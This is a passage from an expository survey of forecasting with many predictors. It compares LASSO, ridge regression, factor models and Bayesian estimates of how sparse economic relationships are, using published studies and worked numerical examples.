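Random folds did surprisingly well in the monthly data, given that they left no gap even at horizons of 24 months. One likely reason is that the standard transformations make most FRED-MD series much less persistent, which keeps $A$ small. The result therefore only weakly supports using random folds with predictors in levels.

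Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tested shrinkage by applying the LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net to the original predictors and to two sets of principal components. None of the nine combinations improved on the plain factor model on average, and for some targets and horizons a sparse model lowered R² by up to 20 points. But Boot and Nibbering found that ridge regression and the LASSO beat factors one month ahead, on average across 130 series. The horizon explains part of the difference. In the first study, alternatives to the factor model reduced accuracy least at short horizons, and penalised regressions on principal components gave the best forecasts of industrial production one and three months ahead.

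Nonlinearity had the largest effect. The study used two nonlinear methods: kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to a very large set of nonlinear functions of the predictors, and random forests, which average many decision trees, each grown on a resample of the data. Both mostly used the same factors and lags as the linear models. Together they raised R² by up to 23 points, with the largest gains at long horizons and in models with many predictors. However, kernel ridge regression could make forecasts worse one month ahead.

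The gains from nonlinearity were larger when economic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were falling. At horizons of nine months or more, a rise of one standard deviation in uncertainty added 18 points to the gains. This effect is large, but its size is uncertain because the test period contains only nineteen separate two-year spans and a few crises. The gains were smaller in Canadian data from 2000 to 2017, which include no housing crash. The fourth feature, a loss function that ignores small errors and penalises large ones less than squared error does, usually made forecasts worse.

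In monthly data, the choice of tuning method changed R² by about one point on average, while the choice between a linear and a nonlinear model often changed it by ten points.

### Choosing the subset size

The forecaster can also use any of these methods to choose $k$. Rolling-origin validation is the simplest, because the forecaster can store the CSR forecasts for every $k$ and use whichever size has the lowest past error. In the equity premium study by Elliott and colleagues, this kind of real-time choice gave a $k$ of 2 or 3 throughout.

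For uncorrelated predictors there is also a formula. Colin Mallows's criterion, a close relative of AIC, adds $2\sigma^2$ per coefficient to the sum of squared residuals. An average of regressions with $k$ coefficients each counts as $k$ coefficients. Let $Q$ be the sum of the squared t-statistics from the regression on all $K$ predictors. The criterion is then lowest at

$$k=K\left(1-\frac KQ\right),$$

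or at zero if $Q$ is less than $K$. On average $Q$ equals $B+K$, where $B$ is the signal strength from the earlier risk formula, and inserting that value gives the best subset size derived there, $k=KB/(B+K)$.

The formula shows that the data contain little information about the best $k$. In the example with ten predictors and $B=2.5$, $Q$ has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 5.5. At the mean, the formula gives the correct answer of 2, but it gives 0 one standard deviation below the mean and 4 one standard deviation above. The risk at either of those sizes is 2.5, compared with 2.0 at the best size and 10 for least squares, so a forecaster who misses the best $k$ by 2 still keeps most of the advantage over least squares.

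The best $k$ may also change over time, as predictors gain and lose predictive power. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Varying Complete Subset Averaging in a Data-Rich Environment*, let both the coefficients and the subset size vary, and choose $k$ at each date by a local leave-$h$-out criterion. The criterion is local because it measures each subset size's performance around that date instead of over the whole sample. Leaving out several observations rather than one limits the leakage of information between neighbouring periods.

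Li and colleagues prove that, in long samples, the chosen $k$ achieves the lowest possible local mean squared error. The result still holds when they condense many predictors into a few factors and average over subsets of those factors. In their simulations and their applications to the equity premium and inflation, the method performs better than standard ways of averaging models. However, a local criterion has fewer observations to work with. A fixed $k$ is already hard to estimate from a full sample, so letting $k$ vary over time should help only if the relationship changes a lot.

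### What a tuned penalty reveals

When cross-validation picks a very weak LASSO penalty, the true relationship is not necessarily dense. For example, *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (Paulin and Elvira, 2026) forecasts hourly ozone at twelve stations in Beijing. VARMA models forecast several series jointly from their past values and past forecast errors. The study compared dense versions, which shrink every coefficient, with sparse ones, which use a LASSO-type penalty. It tuned each method on the last fifth of a training window.

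In every window, tuning selected the weakest available penalty for the sparse method. For forecasts one hour ahead, the sparse models had mean squared errors of 0.25 and 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the best dense model and 0.24 for repeating the last value. Paulin and Elvira conclude that the signal consists of many small links between stations and hours, so a method that sets coefficients to zero discards useful information.

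They caution that the sparse software also estimates the model by a less efficient technique, which may explain part of the gap, and that the result applies to these data, not to sparse methods in general. The large sample is another reason for caution. Three years of hourly data give about 26,000 observations, and the best λ falls as the sample grows, even when the true model is sparse. A λ chosen at the end of the grid also shows that the grid was too short, as with the ridge penalties in the equity premium study.

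The chosen penalty depends on the estimator as well as the data. In simulations with ten series, Paulin and Elvira tuned a limit on how far the coefficients linking different series could differ from zero. As the sample grew from 200 to 800 observations, the tuned limit loosened sixfold in a least-squares version of their model, but on the same data it did not change in a version that also allowed for correlation between the series' errors.

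Even with one estimator and a fixed sample size, the best λ can be almost the same whether the signal is sparse or dense. In the earlier examples with 50 predictors and 200 observations, the LASSO's best penalty is 0.08 when five predictors are strong and the rest worthless, and 0.09 when all 50 are weak. The number of predictors it keeps is also similar, about 16 in the first case and 15 in the second. Comparing forecast errors does distinguish the two cases, since the LASSO clearly beats ridge regression in the first and loses to it in the second. In Beijing, too, the sparse models' poor forecasts are better evidence of a diffuse signal than the cross-validated penalty.

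## Whether economic relationships are sparse

Ridge regression can beat the LASSO even when the true relationship is sparse, so comparing their performance can't show whether the relationship is sparse. Giannone and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2021) therefore tried to estimate the share of relevant predictors directly. They found clear support for a small model in only one of six well-known data sets, and called the usual impression that a few predictors suffice an "illusion of sparsity".

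### Separating selection from shrinkage

Their method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. Each coefficient follows the prior

$$\beta_j=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }1-q,\\ \text{a draw from }N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability }q.\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a predictor enters the model, and $\gamma$ sets the typical size of its coefficient if it does. With $q=1$ every predictor enters and the method is ridge regression. With a small $q$ and a large $\gamma$ the method keeps a few predictors and barely shrinks their coefficients.

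The two numbers have to be separate because dropping predictors and shrinking their coefficients are alternative ways to limit estimation error. A method that can only drop predictors will drop many of them regardless of how many are relevant.

Giannone and colleagues treat all values of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. For $\gamma$ they use the share of the target's variance that standardised predictors would explain,

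$$R^2=\frac{qK\gamma^2}{1+qK\gamma^2},$$

and treat all values of that share as equally likely too. Suppose 130 candidates explain a quarter of the variance. The typical coefficient is then $0.05\sigma$ if all of them enter, and $0.23\sigma$ if only one in twenty does. A larger model therefore comes with smaller coefficients, and the prior leaves it to the data to choose between the two.

### The six data sets

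| Target | Candidates | Observations | Posterior for $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production growth, monthly | 130 | 659 | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | Peaks at 1 |
| US equity premium, annual | 16 | 68 | Peaks at 1, but almost flat |
| Returns on individual US shares, monthly | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Concentrated near 0 |
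| Court rulings on takings of property | 138 | 312 | Peaks at 1 |

The murder data are the one sparse case. The square of income per head enters the model 65% of the time, one other predictor enters about 10% of the time, and the rest less often. In the equity premium data, 68 years of noisy returns hardly move the posterior for $q$ away from the prior. The other four data sets provide real evidence against a very small model.

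A value of 0.23 for industrial production suggests that about 30 of the 130 predictors are relevant, which would be fairly sparse. But Giannone and colleagues found no group of 100 series with inclusion probabilities near zero, as there would be if 30 particular series were clearly the relevant ones. Many different sets of about 30 predictors fit almost equally well, probably because the series overlap so much.

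They also tested forecasts on data held out from estimation. Averaging over models of every size, weighted by posterior probability, generally beat averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in the murder data. Picking one small model usually did even worse, whether they chose it by posterior probability, the LASSO or forward selection. Some of this further loss comes from relying on a single model, and that part isn't evidence about sparsity. An average of many five-predictor models can use dozens of predictors in total.

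### Why a method that assumes sparsity finds it

Suppose 100 uncorrelated predictors all have the same true coefficient and together explain a quarter of the target's variance. With $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, each coefficient is 0.058, less than its standard error of 0.071. In their simulations, Giannone and colleagues set the LASSO penalty with nearly the same theoretical formula as in the previous section, which gives 0.27 here. The LASSO then keeps a predictor only if sampling error raises its estimate to almost five times its true coefficient. It would drop all 100 predictors in about 88% of samples.

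Their simulations show the same pattern with correlated predictors. When all 100 predictors mattered, the LASSO vastly overstated sparsity. A cross-validated penalty would keep more predictors, but as the earlier examples showed, it keeps about the same number whether few or many of them matter.

A Bayesian who assumes a small model gets a similar result. When Giannone and colleagues forced $q$ to be very small, clearer patterns of sparsity appeared in all six data sets. Like the LASSO, a model this small includes whichever of several similar series fits slightly better and leaves out the rest.

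Theorems that guarantee recovery of the right predictors don't settle the matter either, because they generally assume that the true model is small.

### When the method mistakes sparse for dense

Giannone and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had non-zero coefficients. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the target's variance, the most likely value of $q$ was usually close to the true share of non-zero coefficients. When they explained only 5%, it was usually near zero, so the method errs towards sparsity when the signal is weak. The method also worked with heavy-tailed errors, changing volatility and coefficients drawn from other distributions.

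Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Supplement to "Economic Predictions with Big Data"*, looked for cases where the method would wrongly indicate a dense relationship. They began with approximate sparsity, where five predictors had large coefficients and the other 95 had small ones. Together, the small coefficients added only $0.025\sigma^2$ to the target's variance, about as much as the error from estimating five coefficients. The method's estimate of the share of relevant predictors was still close to 5%.

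This eases the concern about false density. However, all 100 coefficients in that test differed from zero, so the true relationship was strictly dense. A low $q$ therefore indicates that few coefficients are large enough to matter, but it is not evidence that the rest are exactly zero.

A high correlation among all the predictors did not mislead the method either. Giannone and colleagues made it fail by building the predictors from a few common factors:

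1. The five or ten relevant predictors were almost or exactly equal to the factors.
2. The irrelevant predictors each contained the factors plus independent noise, with the factors explaining half of their variance on average.
3. All the predictors together explained 25% of the target's variance.

The posterior then often peaked at high values of $q$, because a weighted average of many irrelevant predictors cancels their noise and reproduces the relevant ones. When the predictors explained 50% of the variance, the method again gave the right answer.

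Giannone and colleagues call this case extreme and doubt that it counts as a failure, since the dense model is a good approximation of the sparse one. The case may be more relevant to macroeconomics than they suggest. Eight factors explain about half of the variation in FRED-MD, much as in the simulation, and a broad aggregate such as total employment could be highly correlated with one of them. The result for industrial production therefore doesn't rule out a sparse true model built on a few such aggregates.

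### The objection that the prior creates density

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, added two predictors of random noise to five of the six data sets and re-estimated the model. A method that can identify irrelevant predictors should almost always exclude these two.

| Data set | First noise predictor included | Second noise predictor included |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 1.6% | 3.9% |
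| Industrial production | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Court rulings | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Growth across countries | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Equity premium | 71.0% | 48.4% |

Fava and Lopes explain the high figures by noting that a predictor with a tiny coefficient gives almost the same forecasts as no predictor at all, so we can't distinguish the two from the data. If the predictors are uncorrelated and one has zero sample covariance with the target, its posterior odds of inclusion equal its prior odds multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+T\gamma^2}$. With 90 observations and prior odds of one to one, that predictor has a 47% chance of inclusion if $\gamma=0.05$, but only 17% if $\gamma=0.5$. A model with heavy shrinkage is therefore penalized little for including useless predictors.

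The noise test is most damaging for the equity premium, where the data were uninformative anyway. For growth across countries, the two noise predictors ranked fifth and sixth from the bottom out of 62, so the method rated nearly all the real predictors above them. In the court data, the noise predictors entered the model about 20% of the time, while 106 of the 138 real predictors entered more than half the time in the original model. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of noise predictors per data set, so the exact percentages partly reflect chance.

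Their second test replaced the normal distribution of the non-zero coefficients with a Student-t distribution, which allows more very large coefficients. With the heaviest tails they tried, only 30 of the 138 predictors in the court data entered the model more than half the time. For industrial production, 7 of 130 did, which they suggest could be read as a sparse model.

The court result shows that the answer can depend heavily on the prior. The industrial production result is weaker than it looks, because counting the predictors with an inclusion probability above 50% doesn't measure how many matter. If each of 130 overlapping series had a 23% chance of inclusion, a typical model would contain about 30 of them, but none would pass 50%. Giannone and colleagues had also tried a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution for the non-zero coefficients, and they report results similar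 to their baseline.

In a simulation with 68 observations and 16 predictors, three of them relevant, Fava and Lopes found that a normal prior and a heavy-tailed prior both worked well when the signal was strong. When the relevant predictors explained about 28% of the variance, the normal prior included two irrelevant predictors more than half the time. The heavy-tailed prior did not, but it included one of the relevant predictors less than half the time. Neither prior is clearly better on this evidence, which comes from a single artificial data set at each noise level. Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the original conclusion that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence.

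### Large vector autoregressions

Vector autoregressions, which forecast several series jointly from the past values of all of them, offer another test because they have many coefficients. Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, compared older priors, including the Minnesota prior, with three newer ones that favour a few large coefficients. The Minnesota prior shrinks every coefficient, most heavily those on other series and on distant lags. The newer priors did not systematically improve the forecasts, which is what one would expect if the relationships were dense.

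*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (Gruber and Kastner, 2022) reached a more mixed answer with 21 quarterly US series. It first measured how much the estimated sparsity depends on the prior, using a scale from 0, where all coefficients have the same absolute size, to 1, where only one differs from zero. For the coefficients on other series' lags, the Minnesota prior gave about 0.6. The horseshoe prior, which shrinks most coefficients almost to zero but barely shrinks large ones, gave between 0.75 and 0.95 on the same data.

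The most accurate model varied over time and from one series to another. A version of the Minnesota prior did very well until the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and sparser priors did better afterwards. Weighting the models by their recent performance was practically never worse than using any single one.

A prior can also create sparsity by accident. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) examines priors that allow explosive systems, in which shocks grow without limit. In a large system, such a prior can put nearly all its probability on explosive behaviour, which the data contradict. The paper gives evidence that estimation may then offset this by setting too many coefficients to zero. Fava and Lopes describe the opposite error.

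### Sparsity depends on how the variables are coded

Suppose a target is one unit higher for people aged 50 or over, and age has no other effect. A researcher can code six age groups with an indicator for each group except the youngest or, equivalently, with an indicator for having reached each age threshold.

| Group indicator | Coefficient | Threshold indicator | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
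| Aged 30–39 | 0 | Aged 30 or over | 0 |
| Aged 40–49 | 0 | Aged 40 or over | 0 |
| Aged 50–59 | 1 | Aged 50 or over | 1 |
| Aged 60–69 | 1 | Aged 60 or over | 0 |
| Aged 70–79 | 1 | Aged 70 or over | 0 |

Both codings describe the same relationship, and least squares gives the same forecasts with either. The LASSO gives different forecasts because, before any rescaling, the penalty is $3\lambda$ with group indicators and $\lambda$ with thresholds. With single years of age from 20 to 79, representing the same effect takes 30 non-zero coefficients with group indicators and one with thresholds.

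Whether a relationship is sparse can depend on how the predictors are defined. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) shows this with an age threshold, and the same thing happens with time series. If a target depends on a series' growth over the past year, the model has one non-zero coefficient when the series enters as annual growth and twelve, one for each month, when it enters as monthly growth. FRED-MD's recommended transformations convert many series to monthly growth.

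Kolesár and colleagues show that the choice of which redundant columns to drop can change estimates substantially in practice. They repeated three published studies that estimate a causal effect and use a selection method to choose among many control variables. In a study of Black workers' employment in the US South after the Second World War, the estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on which columns they dropped, with standard errors of about 0.15. Least squares gave 0.12 every time. About three quarters of the papers they surveyed did not describe the coding fully enough to reproduce it.

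They also prove that few ways of coding the predictors make a relationship sparse. If a relationship has one non-zero coefficient and a researcher replaces the predictors with randomly chosen uncorrelated combinations of them, the chance that it is still even approximately sparse is extremely small in a large data set. Researchers don't choose predictors that way, so the result doesn't give the probability of sparsity in a typical study. It does show that expecting sparsity requires a reason specific to the variables, such as a law that applies from a certain age.

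Kolesár and colleagues then tested for sparsity by checking whether a regression on selected variables left much more variation unexplained than least squares on all of them. One of their data sets is essentially the murder data that Giannone and colleagues found to be sparse. The test did not reject sparsity in the regression that explains murder rates ($p=0.43$), but it clearly rejected sparsity when the same controls were used to explain abortion rates ($p=0.004$). Sparsity can therefore depend on the target even when the set of variables is the same.

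How the predictors are coded matters less for forecasting than for estimating a single causal effect. Kolesár and colleagues point out that the coding may hardly change average accuracy over many forecasts, and that a forecaster can compare codings on held-out data.

### Recent evidence from asset pricing

In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*, Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026) asked which sources of risk explain why some shares and corporate bonds earn higher average returns than others. Economists have proposed dozens of candidates, such as the slope of the yield curve. They call these candidates factors, although most are observed series or portfolio returns rather than estimated common components. Dickerson and colleagues considered every combination of them, about 18 quadrillion models.

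Dickerson and colleagues found only five candidate factors that were individually very likely to belong in the model. But a model average that used dozens of candidates explained returns better than any small model, including on data not used for estimation. A prior that imposed sparsity made the results worse, and removing the most likely candidates did little harm. They conclude that the relationship is dense in the observed factors.

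They attribute this to the observed factors being noisy measures of common underlying risks. The best forecast can then be dense, with many nonzero coefficients, even if only one risk drives the target. Suppose that risk is unobserved and has variance one, and ten series each measure it with independent noise of variance one. The best forecast gives every series a coefficient of $1/11$. Its mean squared error for the unobserved risk is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the best forecast from a single series.

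The study is strong evidence against small models of why average returns differ between assets, but it bears only indirectly on regressions that forecast inflation or output. Macroeconomic series also tend to be imperfect measures of a few underlying conditions, though, so the same argument for dense models applies to them.

### What the data can settle

Data of this kind can reveal a few strong predictors when they exist, as the murder data do, and can also show that a group of weak predictors matters. For example, 100 uncorrelated predictors, each with a true coefficient of 0.02 and with $\sigma=1$, would together explain about 4% of the target's variance. With about 760 months of data, slightly less than FRED-MD now contains, a joint test would typically put their combined effect two standard errors from zero.

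Finding out which predictors matter can take more data than economists have. Putting one coefficient of 0.02 two standard errors from zero takes 10,000 months of data, or more than 800 years, and no sample can prove that a coefficient is exactly zero. Economists can reject the claim that a handful of the published series captures everything useful for a particular target, but they cannot distinguish a relationship with 30 non-zero coefficients from one with 30 moderate coefficients and 100 tiny ones. The published estimates of $q$ should not be read as evidence for one over the other.

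## Why a sparse model can forecast well when the truth is dense

A model is true if its non-zero coefficients belong to the predictors that matter, but it can forecast well without being true. A forecast depends only on the coefficients' combined effect, so errors in the coefficients of similar predictors can cancel out.

A method can estimate the coefficients better and still forecast worse. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) gives an example in which two hidden variables drive the target and three series measure each of them almost perfectly. The best forecast spreads its weight evenly within each group of three. The elastic net came much closer to those coefficients than the LASSO did, but the LASSO had the smaller forecast error. The example doesn't rank the two methods, because the comparison held the total size of the coefficients fixed and did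 not tune each method separately.

There are four reasons a sparse fitted model might forecast well when the true relationship is dense, and each depends on a condition that may not hold.

### Some true predictors cost more than they contribute

The weak-predictor rule from the first section implies that dropping an uncorrelated predictor with variance one and true coefficient $\beta$ improves the forecast when $\beta^2<\sigma^2/T$. With $\sigma=1$, a coefficient of 0.05 is worth estimating only with more than 400 observations, or about 33 years of monthly data. When the true relationship is dense, the best forecasting model therefore includes more predictors as the sample grows.

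Dropping a predictor increases forecast error less when it is correlated with the others. Let $R^2$ be the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. Their coefficients can capture that share of its effect, so dropping it adds only $\beta^2(1-R^2)$ to the expected squared forecast error. Dropping it still reduces estimation error by about $\sigma^2/T$. With $T=200$ and a correlation of 0.95 with one other predictor, a predictor with a coefficient as large as 0.22 is better left out, compared with 0.07 for an uncorrelated predictor.

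A sparse model can forecast well when the truth is dense if the forecaster can tell which coefficients are small. Suppose the coefficient $\beta$ of an uncorrelated predictor is exactly at the threshold where keeping the predictor and dropping it both add $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error. Keeping it only if it passes a 5% significance test adds $1.26\sigma^2/T$, because it tends to pass in samples where its estimated coefficient is too large in magnitude.

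### A few series can stand in for a common factor

Suppose each of 100 series equals a common factor plus its own independent noise, and that the factor and the noise each have variance one. Averaging $n$ series reduces the noise variance to $1/n$, so the average tracks a share

$$\frac{1}{1+1/n}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the factor's variance. (This share is the squared correlation between the average and the factor.) Five series track 83% and all 100 track 99%.

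The target is now the factor plus noise with variance one. The best forecast gives each of the 100 series a coefficient of $1/101$, so the true relationship is dense. The last column of the table shows the expected squared error when the forecaster estimates the coefficients from 200 observations. Always forecasting the mean gives 2.00.

| Regression | Share of factor tracked | Error, coefficients known | Error, coefficients estimated |
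|---|---|---|---|
| 1 series | 50% | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 5 series | 83% | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 12 series | 92% | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 50 series | 98% | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| 100 series | 99% | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| The average of all 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Least squares on any five series forecasts far better than least squares on all 100, even though the five-series model wrongly sets the other 95 coefficients to zero. Least squares forecasts best with twelve series. The last row shows that a dense model that uses the factor structure does even better, because it has only one coefficient to estimate.

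A sparse model can forecast well when the truth is dense if a few strong factors drive both the predictors and the target. If the noise in each series has four times the factor's variance, five series together capture only 56% of the factor's variance, and capturing 83% takes 20. With several factors, the forecaster needs a group of series for each one.

In this example the 100 coefficients add up to just under one. As more predictors are added, the total stays just under one, while the sum of squared coefficients shrinks towards zero. Bratsberg and colleagues prove that the sum of absolute coefficients stays bounded in factor models of this kind, and *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves that the sum of squares vanishes as the factors strengthen. The bounded sum of absolute coefficients helps the LASSO, because the method's simplest error bound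 is proportional to that sum times the penalty, regardless of how many coefficients are non-zero.

Bratsberg and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, in which the LASSO's error bound falls with more predictors and rises with more factors. The proof seems to have a gap, because they divide the predictors by a quantity that grows with the number of predictors but do not multiply the coefficients by the same quantity. If they did, the bound would rise roughly with the cube root of the number of predictors.

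The simulations are better evidence. With three factors and 100 observations, the LASSO's forecast error relative to always predicting the mean fell as the number of predictors grew to 10,000, even though its coefficients moved further from the true ones. These results used the best penalty in each case.

In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) had already proposed this explanation for macroeconomic data. They forecast US industrial production and consumer price inflation a year ahead from 131 monthly series, using ten-year rolling windows. For industrial production, the lowest mean squared errors relative to a random walk were 0.54 for principal components, 0.56 for ridge regression and 0.60 for the LASSO. For inflation, they were 0.55, 0.62 and 0.59.

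The LASSO did best with about ten predictors, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with forecasts from ten components. This is consistent with the ten series being proxies for the factors. However, the accepted manuscript prints the same correlations for both targets at every model size, so one set was probably copied by mistake. De Mol and colleagues also found that the selected series changed over time but mostly stayed within the same economic categories.

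### The omitted coefficients may be small

A sparse model also loses little accuracy if the true coefficients decline quickly when ranked by size. This is approximate sparsity, which *Machine Learning for Financial Forecasting, Planning and Analysis* (2021) describes as needing only a limited number of predictors to approximate the true relationship accurately enough. A reasonable standard is that omitting the other predictors adds no more to the forecast error than estimating the included predictors' coefficients does.

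The table compares three dense relationships, each with 100 uncorrelated predictors, $T=200$, $\sigma=1$ and squared coefficients that sum to 0.41. In the second column, the forecaster knows which predictors have the largest coefficients and keeps the best number of them. The LASSO and ridge regression are fitted without this knowledge, but with their best penalties.

| Coefficient on predictor $j$ | Excess error, largest coefficients known | LASSO | Ridge regression |
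|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5/j$ | 0.07 (keeps 7) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| $0.28/\sqrt j$ | 0.22 (keeps 15) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.064 for all | 0.41 (keeps none) | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the first row, omitting 93 predictors adds 0.031 to the error and estimating the other seven adds 0.035. Selection works very well there, even though every coefficient differs from zero. In the second row, the coefficients fall too slowly for selection to work as well, and the LASSO does slightly worse than ridge regression. Ridge regression has the same error in every row because, with uncorrelated predictors, its error depends only on the sum of squared coefficients.

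*Bridging factor and sparse models* (2021) shows that strong common factors are compatible with a weak form of sparsity in what the factors leave unexplained.

### Relationships may change

Small models are not necessarily more robust to changing relationships, although it is often argued that they are. Suppose a coefficient moves from $\beta$ to $\beta+\delta$ after the estimation period, where $\delta$ averages zero and is unrelated to $\beta$. Keeping the predictor adds $\sigma^2/T$ plus the average of $\delta^2$ to the expected squared forecast error, while dropping it adds $\beta^2$ plus the average of $\delta^2$. Since the change adds the same amount in both cases, the rule for dropping a predictor stays the same.

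Small models have an advantage if coefficients tend to move towards zero over time. If the new coefficient is a fraction $c$ of the old one, keeping the predictor adds $(1-c)^2\beta^2+\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error, while dropping it adds $c^2\beta^2$. If the coefficient has fallen by at least half, dropping the predictor is better however long the old sample was. Shrinking the estimated coefficient would also help, and usually more.

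Sparse models also gain if the forecaster responds to change by discarding old data. With 400 observations and $\sigma=1$, least squares has an excess error of 0.01 with five uncorrelated predictors and 0.14 with 50. With only the latest 80 observations, the excess errors are 0.07 and 1.72.

De Mol and colleagues provide a rough test, because macroeconomic series became much harder to predict after the mid-1980s. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a random walk.

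| Method | Production, 1971–84 | Production, 1985–2002 | Inflation, 1971–84 | Inflation, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| Three components | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| LASSO, ten predictors | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 1.14 |
| LASSO, five predictors | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, heavy shrinkage | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

In the later period, the LASSO lost less accuracy than the principal components did. But heavily shrunk ridge regression did better than either while keeping all 131 series, so the advantage seems to come from cautious forecasts rather than from selecting few predictors. De Mol and colleagues suggest that combining all the series may protect against instability, since no single broken relationship then matters much. This is weak evidence for small models, and instability has the least support of the four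 reasons.

### Simulations with common factors

Smeekes and Wijler (2018), in *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods*, tested how well penalised regressions forecast when factors drive the data. They generated 50 series from one or four factors, made the target the sum of the factors plus noise, and compared forecasts over 1,000 samples. The errors below are relative to a regression on principal components that uses the true number of factors.

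| Method | One factor, independent noise | One factor, correlated noise | Four factors, independent noise | Four factors, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best factor model | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LASSO | 1.15 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 1.17 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Elastic net | 1.09 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| Ridge regression | 1.35 | 0.27 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Least squares, all 50 series | 1.87 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 0.36 |
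| Series the LASSO kept | 20 | 39 | 20 | 43 |

With independent noise, the LASSO's mean squared error was only 15 to 22% higher than that of principal components, even though its assumption of sparsity was false and the factor models were given the correct number of factors. The 20 series it selected together captured at least 93% of the factors' variation. This supports the argument that a few series can stand in for the factors, although the correctly specified factor models still forecast better. Setting 40% of the links between series and factors to zero barely changed the results.

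With correlated noise, the penalised regressions cut the error by two thirds or more. Smeekes and Wijler conclude that these methods are more robust than factor models even when the data have a factor structure. They may be right, but sparsity can't be the reason here, because the LASSO kept about 40 of the 50 series and least squares on all 50 did nearly as well.

The construction of the noise explains the result. The noise in each series combines twice its own shock with the shocks of the two neighbouring series. If we add up the series with alternating signs, each shock enters once with a weight of 2 and twice with a weight of −1, so it cancels except near the ends of the list. The links to the factor are random and do not cancel, so the sum reveals the factor almost exactly. A regression can find such combinations, while principal components discard them because their variance is low.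 This construction also raises the noise variance in each series from 1 to 8, which makes the factors harder to estimate for reasons other than correlation. Economic data are unlikely to contain cancellations this exact.

The case for the LASSO is stronger if the truth might be sparse. In another set of simulations, five of 50 observed series drove the target. The best factor model's mean squared error was nine times that of least squares on the right five series when the series were uncorrelated, and 2.6 times when they were correlated. The LASSO's error was only 1.2 and 1.1 times that of least squares. The LASSO lost a little when factors drove the data, much less than factor models lost here. However, these targets were unusually predictable, with a signal ten times as variable as the noise. A weaker signal would make it harder for the LASSO to find the right series.

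### Simulations with cointegration

Smeekes and Wijler also studied cointegration, in simulations without common factors. Three random walks determined the level the target returned to, and the other candidate predictors were irrelevant. Smeekes and Wijler left out factor models, which had done poorly in preliminary tests. The table gives mean squared errors with 50 candidates, relative to least squares on the three relevant series.

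| | Irrelevant series all stationary | Half of them random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all 50 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Ridge regression | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| LASSO | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Samples in which the adaptive LASSO found exactly the right series | 62% | 4% |

In the last column, the adaptive LASSO forecast best despite selecting the wrong model in 96% of samples. With 100 candidates, it selected the right model in 0.2% of samples, yet its error was 1.60, compared with 6.88 for ridge regression. These results show that good forecasts are poor evidence that the selected predictors are the right ones. Because the true model is sparse in this design, they do not show that sparse models can forecast well when the true model is dense.

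The results also depended on how quickly the target returned to its long-run level. When the target closed the whole gap within a period, the adaptive LASSO forecast better from the raw series than from series differenced according to unit-root tests, with mean squared errors of 5.5 and 7.7 in the random-walk case. When the target closed only a tenth of the gap, differencing gave the better forecasts, with an error of 2.1 compared with 5.6 for the raw series. With differenced data, the method selected almost no predictors and essentially forecast the average.

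### The application to US data

For the application, Smeekes and Wijler used 133 FRED-MD series from 1959 to mid-2015, transformed to remove trends. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indices, one and twelve months ahead, from ten-year rolling windows. At twelve months, most of the factor models were significantly more accurate than an autoregression for the real series. Only methods with a LASSO-type penalty were significantly more accurate than the autoregression for the consumer price indices.

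A stricter procedure that compares all the methods at once ruled out very few of them. The clearest exception was real income, for which it rejected the LASSO-type methods. The split between activity and prices is therefore only suggestive, but it is consistent with common factors mattering more for some targets than for others.

Smeekes and Wijler also checked whether the LASSO was choosing among interchangeable series, in which case closely related series should replace one another over time. They found only mild signs of this among the five housing series it selected most often when forecasting industrial production. The two most correlated series, housing starts and building permits in the Northeast, tended to be selected together. They take this as anecdotal evidence that each series adds information and that changing relationships may explain some of the changes in selection. But neighbouring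 ten-year windows share 119 of their 120 months, so the 515 re-estimations contain far fewer than 515 independent selections.

### Many weak, uncorrelated predictors

Selection fails when none of the four reasons applies. In the earlier example with 100 uncorrelated predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.064, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, the predictors together explain 29% of the target's variance. But any five of them capture only 5% of the predictable variation, whereas five series captured 83% of the factor's variance in the stand-in example.

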